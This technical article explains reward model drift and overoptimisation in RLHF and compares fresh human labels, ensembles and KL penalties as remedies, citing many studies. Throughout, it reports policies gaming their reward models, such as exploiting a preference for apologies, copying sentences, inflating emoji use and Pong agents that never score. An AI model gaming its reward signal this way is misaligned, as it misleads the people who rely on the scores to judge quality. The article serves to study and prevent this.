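# Fresh human labels, robust reward models and KL penalties as responses to reward model drift

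## How a reward model goes out of date as the policy trains

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for tasks such as summarising a post or giving advice, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Having people score every answer produced in training would be too slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose, and use its predictions as the training signal. The reward model learns from answers that the language model wrote at one point in time. As training changes the language model, its answers look less and less like the ones people judged. Researchers often see the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

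### The training loop

The usual starting point is still the method that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They began with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. For each post, they drew pairs of summaries from this model and several other sources, and hired labellers to choose the better summary in each pair. Each choice was recorded as a label. They fitted a reward model to the labels, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model, known as the policy, to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Collecting labels, fitting the reward model and training the policy make up one round, and developers can run further rounds with summaries from the new policy.

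The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. Labels are choices and not numbers, so developers need a formula that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary.

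During reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This happens hundreds of thousands of times in a typical experiment, and no person reads the answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that collecting human feedback live at this stage would cost too much because the policy generates so many responses.

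### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Researchers measure how far the policy has moved with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Each answer has one probability under the current policy and another under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over answers written by the current policy and measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical. At 20 nats, a typical answer is e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as likely under the current policy as under the reference. Over an answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is a factor of only about 1.22 per token.

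Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to exploit a reward model and involves no training. A developer draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. The conventional formula for the resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers moves the distribution by about 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 moves it by only about 10. Best-of-n is easy to analyse, so many experiments use it alongside reinforcement learning or instead of it.

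### Why drift makes the scores unreliable

Drift is the growing difference between the answers the policy now writes and those the reward model learned from. The policy comes to favour answers that were rare in the label data or missing from it, and predicting well on the old answers does not guarantee predicting well on the new ones, as the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured this failure in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. Accuracy dropped on unfamiliar prompts and on unfamiliar answers, and the reward model was more sensitive to the change in answers, which is the kind of change reinforcement learning produces.

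Training against the score also skews the reward model's errors towards scores that are too high, because the policy learns to write more of the answers the reward model overrates and fewer of those it underrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which the policy then exploited. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives other examples, such as long, confident but unhelpful answers, and rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model rewards them. This general pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, is called overoptimisation.

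Evidence from real people is scarce, but Stiennon and colleagues collected some by training policies against an earlier version of their reward model and asking labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The training ranged from light to very heavy, and one heavily trained policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences, meaning that people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

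Drift can be tested more cheaply, without collecting new labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) split its label data into two halves, fitted a reward model to each, and trained policies against only the first model. The two models' scores agreed early in training and then diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. The paper calls this inconclusive, since two reward models of the same kind may share mistakes. If they do, the gap between their scores understates how much accuracy the first model has lost.

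### Why more of the old labels are not enough

One might hope that enough labels on the old answers would cure the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that they would not. Any reward model can represent only a limited set of scoring functions, and human judgement is generally not among them. Fitting therefore finds a compromise: the function with the lowest average loss, where each kind of answer counts as often as it appears in the data. Call the best compromise for the old answers θ°, and the best one for the policy's present answers θ*. Unlimited labels on old answers lead to θ°. But θ* is by definition the best available on the new answers, so

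loss of θ° on the new answers ≥ loss of θ* on the new answers,

and the two are typically equal only at the first training step.

Suppose people like 200-word answers best, and the reward model can only fit a straight line relating score to length. The old policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words. People prefer longer answers in that range, so the fitted line slopes upward. Training against this reward model then pushes the policy to write 300-word answers. At that length people prefer shorter answers, but the reward model still gives longer ones higher scores. A million more labels on the old policy's answers would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but the slope would still have the wrong sign for 300-word answers.

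Ackermann and colleagues built a small demonstration of this, with a bumpy reward over two dimensions and a reward model with just four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model rapidly got worse at ranking pairs of the policy's own actions, and the true reward rose and then fell. Their proposed remedy reweights the old labels to suit the new policy. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to match human judgement exactly. If it could, θ° and θ* would be the same function, and the remaining problem would be an ordinary shortage of labels. The inequality also doesn't show how large the loss is.

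Making the reward model larger may not fully solve the problem, because even a very large one must give each answer a single score. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences, and the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs appear most often in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues more generally that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that wrote the answers, even with infinite data. It proposes instead a model that compares two answers directly. In the ideal case, such a model does not depend on which policy wrote them, though with finite data it still may.

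Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, do attach a quantity to the problem. They prove that the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most

C × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training answers),

where C is 1 if the policy has not moved (and the prompts are the same) and grows as the policy puts weight on answers that were rare in the training data. Formally C is √(1 + χ²), with χ² a relative of KL divergence that weighs large probability ratios more heavily. The bound is very loose at realistic distances. Since 1 + χ² is never smaller than e^KL, a policy 20 nats away has a C of at least e^10, about 22,000, and rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1. So the result is useful for seeing which quantities matter, and much less so for predicting how large the error will be in a given run.

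A reward model does not always become less accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge model to estimate the probability that an answer was correct, and checked the estimates against an answer key for all 25,600 answers the policy wrote in each run. The gap between the reward and actual correctness stayed flat throughout training. However, these questions had right answers, and there is no answer key for the quality of a summary or a story.

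### The gold and proxy method

Tracking true quality through a training run would take many fresh human labels at every stage, because the differences are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. This model had 6 billion parameters and had itself been trained on human labels. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised against them using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. They could then compute the gold score of any answer without collecting more human labels, and see how it diverged from the proxy score.

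Most of what researchers know about overoptimisation comes from this method or a close variant. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes nearly all earlier work as synthetic in this sense and calls the difference from real settings an important concern.

The method measures how far a small proxy model departs from a large gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. The gold model's labels are also always consistent, while human judges disagree. In the summarisation project, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Gold and proxy models often share an architecture and much of their training text, so they may also share mistakes that a person would catch.

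The gold model can also become unreliable as the policy's outputs move away from the data it was trained on. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on Reddit votes for short stories. It agreed with 79% of held-out votes on stories by human writers, but that figure doesn't measure how well it judges stories from a heavily trained policy. In one configuration, when the policy's gold rating was at its highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A person reading many of these stories would probably have rated them lower.

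### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- for best-of-n, true reward = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, true reward = d(α − β log d)

"True" here means the gold model's score. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strong the later decline is. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

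If the true reward in reinforcement learning follows the curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, it peaks at log d = α/β − 1, where it equals βd. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a true reward of about 1.8. Lowering β to 0.35 moves the peak to about 41 nats and raises the true reward there to about 2.2.

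| KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward, β = 0.4 | True reward, β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 41 | 6.4 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 | 1.94 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.01 | 1.53 |

Cutting β by an eighth doubles how far the policy can move before quality starts to fall, and raises peak quality by a quarter. The two cases are almost indistinguishable early on, so a developer could learn little from the first few nats of a run about where the peak lies. By 148 nats, the policy with β = 0.4 has lost almost all the quality it gained, while its proxy score would still be rising.

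Gao and colleagues read the two coefficients as different kinds of error. Even among familiar answers, part of any high score is luck, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. They link this effect to α. It makes quality grow more slowly than the score suggests, but under their simple model of noise it never makes quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution, which they link to β. Lambert instead says that the trouble lies in a metric that "was never quite right" and not in a failure to generalise to new examples. The distinction matters in practice because labels on the policy's new answers can repair a failure to generalise far more readily than they can repair a flawed metric.

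The models in these experiments were small by today's standards, and the fitted coefficients are out of date, but the shape of the curves has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a KL figure in nats is hard to interpret without knowing the method.

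### Reward model size and number of labels

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, where α was nearly the same for every reward model size and β fell smoothly as size increased. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better at the start, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

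More labels also helped reward models of every size once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons, and larger models generally improved faster. With fewer comparisons, all of them did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different labels gave a substantial gain, but going over the same labels four times gave none. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for how the number of labels affects α and β.

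In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a theory in which the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labels and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 synthetic labels. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and slightly less with noisy ones, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments involved no people, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. The theory also assumes that developers choose which pairs to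 label in advance, without knowing which answers are good. It therefore predicts quickly diminishing returns from adding more labels of this kind, but does not address the effect of labeling the policy's latest answers.

Developers can check a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs beforehand, but this may not predict whether it will stay reliable as the policy trains. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out loss were equally robust. Raychev and colleagues later got less encouraging results with proxies that were judges, which read two stories and named the better one. Judges that reasoned in writing before the verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against a judge that gave its verdict immediately reached a higher peak gold rating. The researchers also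 trained the two kinds of judge differently, so written reasoning may not be the cause. Among the reasoning judges, training against one with 79.2% accuracy worked better than training against a later version with 82.3%.

### Where the three responses act

Developers can intervene at three points in this loop. First, they can change the data by collecting new labels on the current policy's answers and using them to retrain or update the reward model, which is called a refresh. The reward model's training data then matches the kind of answers the policy gives, until further training changes the policy. Second, they can change the score, for instance by combining several reward models and lowering the score of answers on which the models disagree, so that a mistake in any one model has less effect on the reward. Third, they can leave the data and the reward model alone and limit how far the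 policy moves. A KL penalty does this by subtracting from the reward an amount proportional to the KL divergence, which keeps the policy near the answers that people have judged.

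## Refreshing the reward model in rounds with new human labels

A refresh updates the label data to match the current policy. The policy drifts again once it trains against the new reward model, so developers usually plan several rounds.

### The steps of one refresh

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair. These choices are the new labels.
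3. Developers decide what to do with the old labels. They can pool them with the new ones, discard them, or draw a fixed-size sample from all rounds so that the training set doesn't grow.
4. They retrain the reward model, often starting from the same pretrained model each time. They may also keep the reward models from earlier rounds and combine them with the new one.
5. They choose where the policy restarts: from the supervised model, from the latest policy, or from a blend of earlier models.
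6. They train the policy against the new reward model. Its answers can then supply the pairs for the next round.

The choices in steps 3 and 5 affect each other. Suppose again that people like 200-word answers best, and that a policy which began by writing 50 to 150 words now writes about 300. The new pairs contain answers of 250 to 350 words, and people mostly choose the shorter one. A straight-line reward model trained only on these labels gives shorter answers higher scores at every length, which is the right correction for the current policy. But if the policy restarts from the supervised model, which writes 50 to 150 words, this reward model will push it towards even shorter answers, which people like less. A straight line can't fit the pooled old and new labels well either, because they pull its slope in opposite directions. A reward model that can fit a curve can use both sets of labels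 and place the peak near 200 words.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found something similar with a simulated running robot in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They varied how long the robot trained between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of labels the same. Longer training produced a better runner, but the reward model was worse for training a new robot from scratch. With longer training, most of the labelled clips showed good running, and the researchers suspect that the reward model had too few examples of the transition from bad running to good. The labels came from a known reward function, and the effect didn't appear in a simpler grid-like environment.

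### Early comparisons of labels collected before and during training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the first comparisons, using simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers normally collected labels throughout training, at a gradually falling rate. For one test they collected all the labels at the start, 700 for each robot task and about 5,000 for each Atari game. A program that could read the true score chose the better clip in each pair. Agents trained only on these early labels did poorly and sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue during training. However, their agents started out moving at random, so the early clips showed almost no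 competent play. A language model already writes passable answers before reinforcement learning starts, so relying on early labels may do less harm.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), researchers froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. These reward models had received labels throughout the original training. In three of nine games, the new agents did much worse than the old ones, and the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. When feedback continued during training, agents sometimes exploited the reward model for a while until new labels corrected it, and the researchers found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. A reward model that worked for one policy through the end of training may therefore fail when a new policy is trained on it from scratch.

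*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is the early comparison closest to present practice. The researchers trained a 774-million-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For one version, they used 60,000 human labels on answers from the original model. For the other, they used the same number of labels but collected most of them during training, and retrained the reward model 19 times. Labellers preferred the second version's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, the two methods gave nearly equal results with 5,000 labels each. The researchers thought this might be because the style tasks need so little data. They also held the policies for these tasks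 to a KL divergence of 6 to 10 nats, so there was little drift for fresh labels to correct.

The summarisation result is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Training with human labels was too expensive to repeat many times, and results varied considerably between runs. In the same tests, a Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels should not have made the policy worse, so chance probably moved that result by at least 10 points. By comparison, the win rate for labels collected during training was 14 points above an even split.

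Fresh labels also cannot correct mistakes the labellers make. The Reddit policy learned to copy whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, and the news policy 98% of the time. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones by wide margins, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues had not told them to penalise copying. Collecting labels continuously made quality control harder, and the researchers failed to catch the problem. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

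### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the first systematic study of overoptimisation over several refreshes. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than people, supplied every label and judged the results. Outside researchers often have to work this way because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data and collection methods as of 2026.

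The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model chose between them, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the choices. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps on different prompts and tested it every 300 steps on another 2,000 prompts. Most results cover eight repetitions with different random seeds. The KL penalty took only 0.02 points off the reward at a KL divergence of 200 nats, so it did almost nothing to keep the policy close to where it began.

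In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the policy moved more than about 200 nats, and became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores even at these distances, however the researchers combined the labels. Pooling all the labels worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The methods already ranked in the same order by the second round. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after four.

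Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of the proxy's and gold model's scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. An average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. In every round the two distributions grew closer at first and then moved apart at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round. By this measure, reward models trained on only the latest labels did well in the final round, even though pooling labels across rounds gave better policies. This may be because two models can have the same distribution of scores but give the high scores to different answers.

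### Fresher labels and more labels

A refresh with pooling trains the reward model on answers from a more recent policy and also on more labels. Several comparisons in the experiment help to separate the effects of these two changes, though one important comparison is missing. The table covers policies that restarted from the supervised model in every round.

| Reward model | Labels in training set | Source of the answers | Result |
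|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1,000 | Supervised model | Gold score negative beyond about 200 nats |
| Round 4, latest labels | 1,000 | Round 3 policy | Gold score stays positive |
| Round 4, sample from all rounds | 1,000 | Supervised model and policies from rounds 1 to 3 | Slightly better than latest labels |
| Round 4, pooled labels | 4,000 | Supervised model and policies from rounds 1 to 3 | Best, mainly at 50 to 200 nats |
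| Missing control | 4,000 | Supervised model | Not tested |

In the first two rows, both reward models learned from 1,000 labels, but only the one whose labels covered recent answers prevented the collapse. This result comes from four seeds instead of eight because the researchers ran short of computing power. A developer who uses only the latest 1,000 labels still has to buy all 4,000, since the earlier ones helped to train the policy that wrote the latest answers.

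Most of pooling's extra advantage in round 4 seems to come from having four times as many labels. Drawing 1,000 labels from all four rounds did only slightly better than using the latest 1,000, so a wider mix of answers made little difference by itself. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reward models trained on more labels are harder to overoptimise.

Neither the paper nor its appendices include a control run that uses 4,000 labels on the supervised model's answers, all collected before training. Without that control, we can't tell from the experiment whether spreading 4,000 labels over four rounds is better than collecting them all at the start, or how much of the pooled policy's improvement over round 1 came from fresh answers. The control might do well because it could use 4,000 different prompts, whereas the experiment reused the same 1,000 in each round.

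The small number of labels makes the question more important. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. If a similar threshold applied here, the first-round reward model had too few labels, and pooling would have helped simply by raising the total above the threshold. A developer who already has tens of thousands of labels might gain much less from pooling, and the effect of using fresh labels could also differ.

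Anthropic ran an experiment close to the missing control, using human labels and 52-billion-parameter policies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two runs with the same settings. One used about 44,000 labels, mostly on answers from the company's early models. The other used about 15,000 of these, plus 15,000 on the highest-scoring of several sampled answers and 15,000 on answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Since both runs used the same number of labels, the advantage must have come from which answers people had judged.

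This is the best direct evidence from real labellers that fresh labels help, but it comes from one pair of runs, both trained only for helpfulness. The reinforcement learning prompts also differed between the runs, because they came partly from the label data. And the policies that wrote the newest answers had benefited from earlier labels, including many outside the mixture. The experiment shows that a mixed set of 44,000 labels is more useful than a set from the starting models. It doesn't answer the harder question of whether the whole process of producing such a mixture is worth its cost to a developer starting with no labels.

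Both effects appear in the bound of Tang and colleagues. More labels can reduce the reward model's error on its training answers, while labels on newer answers can reduce C, the factor that grows with drift. The theory gives no rule for dividing a budget between the two. Experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) support the concern about C. Reward models that ranked other models' answers accurately but the policy's own answers poorly trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A policy's own answers are usually, but not always, the best ones to label. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that some weaker models learned more from other models' answers at first, though it used a training method without a separate reward model.

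*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how much Meta's reward models improved when they received new human labels. The paper describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. Between September and December 2024, the team trained four successive reward models, each on all the labels collected so far. On batches of labels about existing conversations that were collected after a reward model was trained, its accuracy was about 55% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Once the training data included a batch, accuracy on it was about 72% to 75%. For labels from annotators' own chats with the characters, accuracy was 50% to 55% on later batches and 61% to 67% once the training data included them.

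Later reward models kept their accuracy on the older batches, so pooling caused little forgetting. The new labels also did little to improve accuracy on those batches, which suggests that each batch contained something distinct. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict between batches to keeping their annotation guidelines almost unchanged. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap came from drift, because the users' prompts and the product's features also changed between batches. Still, the figures show how quickly a reward model can become nearly useless on new conversations, even with 70 billion parameters.

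*FLOORA* (2026), a study of a small language model for architectural design, also makes it hard to separate the effects of label quantity and freshness. The researchers retrained the system on increasingly large sets of expert feedback, from 1,500 to 9,000 examples, added in the order they were collected. Performance generally rose and the gains tended to shrink, but one of the largest gains came with the last 1,500 examples. Those were the most recent and came from a better model, so either the quantity or the freshness of the labels could explain the gain.

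### Combining reward models from different rounds

Pooling makes the training set larger each round. As an alternative, Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model on a single round's labels and then combined the models. They tried three ways of doing this. For reward models r₁ to r_k with parameters φ₁ to φ_k:

- mean ensemble: reward = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- worst-case ensemble: reward = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k
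- weight averaging: one reward model with parameters (φ₁ + … + φ_k) / k

With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither the mean ensemble nor weight averaging clearly improved on using only the latest reward model. Both also did worse than pooling. By round 4 all three methods had used the same 4,000 labels, but fitting one reward model to all of them worked better than fitting four models to 1,000 each and averaging their outputs or weights.

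A likely reason is that each reward model was trained on only one policy's answers. The model trained on the third policy's pairs has seen answers typical of that policy, but the other three models may score such answers unreliably. Averaging then dilutes a well-informed score with poor ones. This experiment largely copied the simulated set-up of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), but that paper and other earlier work on ensembles did not combine models trained on such different answers.

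Every approach gave better policies with reward models of 160 million parameters than with the smaller ones. The two ensembles improved most and came close to the result of pooling by the fourth round. Larger models may generalise better to answers from other rounds, so that their scores are still worth combining. But both sizes are tiny by current standards, and two are too few to establish a trend. An ensemble also has to run every reward model on every answer, while weight averaging leaves only one model to run.

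### Where the policy restarts

The safest choice in these experiments was to restart from the supervised model every round, and Anthropic did the same in its 2022 project. Restarting prevents bad behavior learned in one round from carrying over to the next, but it also discards everything else the policy learned, so previous rounds affect it only through the reward model. This limits how much further training can achieve, because the policy has to relearn the same behavior each round.

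Continuing from the latest policy avoided the repetition but worked badly. These policies overoptimised early and again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies trained with the same kind of label sample, but restarted from the supervised model, improved every time. A better reward model is of limited use to a badly overoptimised policy, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy still writes, and after long training its answers had become much less varied.

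The researchers also tried a compromise, which sets the parameters at the start of round k to

start_k = (1 − η) × start_{k−1} + η × policy_{k−1}

where policy_{k−1} is the policy at the end of the previous round. With η = 1, this is the same as continuing from the latest policy. Smaller values keep part of what the policy learned but pull it back towards its previous starting point. On average these policies improved steadily over the four rounds, though they did not catch up with full restarts, and the runs that had overoptimised most severely still didn't recover. The larger reward model helped considerably. Wolf and colleagues think that the compromise could eventually match or beat full restarts with more rounds, which they did not test.

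### Too few refreshes, too many, and too little variety

If developers refresh the reward model too rarely, the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Version 12 of Meta's chat model is an example from a real product. On users' conversations, the reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta released the version to a random group of users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and the number of users who engaged barely changed. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data for the next versions, and began treating a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement is a questionable measure of quality, but the reward model was meant to predict it.

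Refreshing too often wastes labels. If the policy has barely changed, the new pairs resemble the old ones, and labelers mostly confirm what the reward model already predicts well. Labels can also become less informative as the policy improves, because good answers are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model had trained on labels from every stage, but it correctly predicted 74% of choices between answers from early models and only 67% of choices between answers from later policies.

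New labels are less useful when the policy has lost variety. If it writes almost the same answer twice, people choose between the two more or less at random, and the label gives little information about what makes an answer good. The labels also miss some of the reward model's mistakes. For example, if the reward model wrongly gives low scores to answers that admit uncertainty, the policy stops writing them, so they never appear in the pairs and labellers can't correct the mistake. Labellers soon correct scores that are too high, because the policy writes those answers often.

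Anthropic partly dealt with this by collecting answers from several snapshots of the policy at once, from different points in training and different rounds. Restarting from the supervised model also restores some variety. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that ordinary sampling relies entirely on the policy's randomness to produce useful pairs, and describes methods that encourage answers whose quality is uncertain.

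Even with enough variety, repeated refreshes may not settle on a good reward model. Wolf and colleagues discuss this using the theory of performative prediction, which studies predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. In this theory, a reward model is stable if retraining it on answers from the policy it produces gives the same reward model. Repeated retraining reliably converges to a stable reward model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a slight change in scores can make a quite different kind of answer the most rewarding.

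Even if further refreshes no longer changed the reward model, it could still be wrong. It could predict people's choices well on everything the policy writes, yet undervalue better answers that the policy never produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns of a related outcome, in which the policy and the reward model adapt to each other and settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

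## How often to refresh, and which answers people should label

A developer who refreshes the reward model every few thousand labels still trains the policy for long stretches against a reward model that is going out of date. Updating the reward model after every small batch of labels would shorten those stretches. Developers can also choose which answers people compare, since the reward model can already predict people's choices for many pairs and would learn little from those labels. Researchers at Google DeepMind combined the two ideas in 2026 and needed a tenth as many labels. However, some other experiments have found that choosing pairs works no better than picking them at random.

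### Four ways to collect labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters in four ways. Instead of human labellers, they used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers, converted the scores into a probability of winning with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew the winner at random using that probability. An answer with a 70% chance of winning therefore lost 30% of the time, which imitates some of the inconsistency of human labellers.

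The researchers had 200,000 training prompts and collected one label per prompt, in batches of 64.

| Method | Source of the answers | Reward model updates | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | One fit to all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Policy from the latest refresh | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels) | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Every batch (64 labels) | Random, from 16 answers |
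| Information-directed | Current policy | Every batch (64 labels) | Most disputed, from 16 answers |

At each refresh, the periodic method trains the reward model on the pooled old and new labels and restarts the policy from the supervised model. Frequent refreshes require much more reward model training because the reward model goes over the old labels again each time. With k equally spaced refreshes, it processes (k + 1)/2 times as much data as in a single pass. That is 4.5 times as much for eight refreshes, and more than 1,500 times as much for a refresh after each of 3,125 batches. The online method avoids this repetition by making a small adjustment to the existing reward model and policy after each batch.

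### Keeping continuous training stable

In all four methods, the policy learns from comparisons between its own answers. If the reward model predicts that an answer has probability p of beating another, the training signal for that answer is p − 1/2. A positive signal makes the policy more likely to give that answer, and a negative signal makes it less likely to.

A KL term also pulls the policy towards an anchor, which is a running average of the policy's own parameters:

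new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × current policy

Here η is between 0 and 1. At η = 0.99, the anchor trails the policy by roughly 100 updates. A KL penalty with a fixed reference policy limits how far the policy can move in total, whereas a moving anchor mainly limits how fast it changes, so over a long run it can end up far from where it began. This is less risky if people keep labeling the answers the policy currently writes.

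Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, so for the online and information-directed methods, Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. If the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of beating another, the signals for the two answers are normally +0.2 and −0.2. With ε = 0.05, an invented value, they become +0.25 and −0.15. Training with the nudge did not collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint could also deal with the collapse, but both gave worse policies. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. One possibility is that making a bad answer less likely shifts probability to answers the policy has never sampled, some of them worse, and the nudge weakens this effect.

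They also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, with no reward model. The best version did somewhat better than the offline method but fell well short of the online one.

### A reward model with 100 heads

To choose useful pairs, developers need to measure what the reward model has yet to learn. The information-directed method does this by adding 100 small heads to the reward model's main network and comparing their scores. Each head sums the outputs of two small networks, one that keeps its random starting parameters and one that learns from the labels. Where there are plenty of labels, the second network learns to cancel out the first one's random contribution, and the heads' scores become similar. The scores differ where labels are few, because the random contributions remain. Together, the heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

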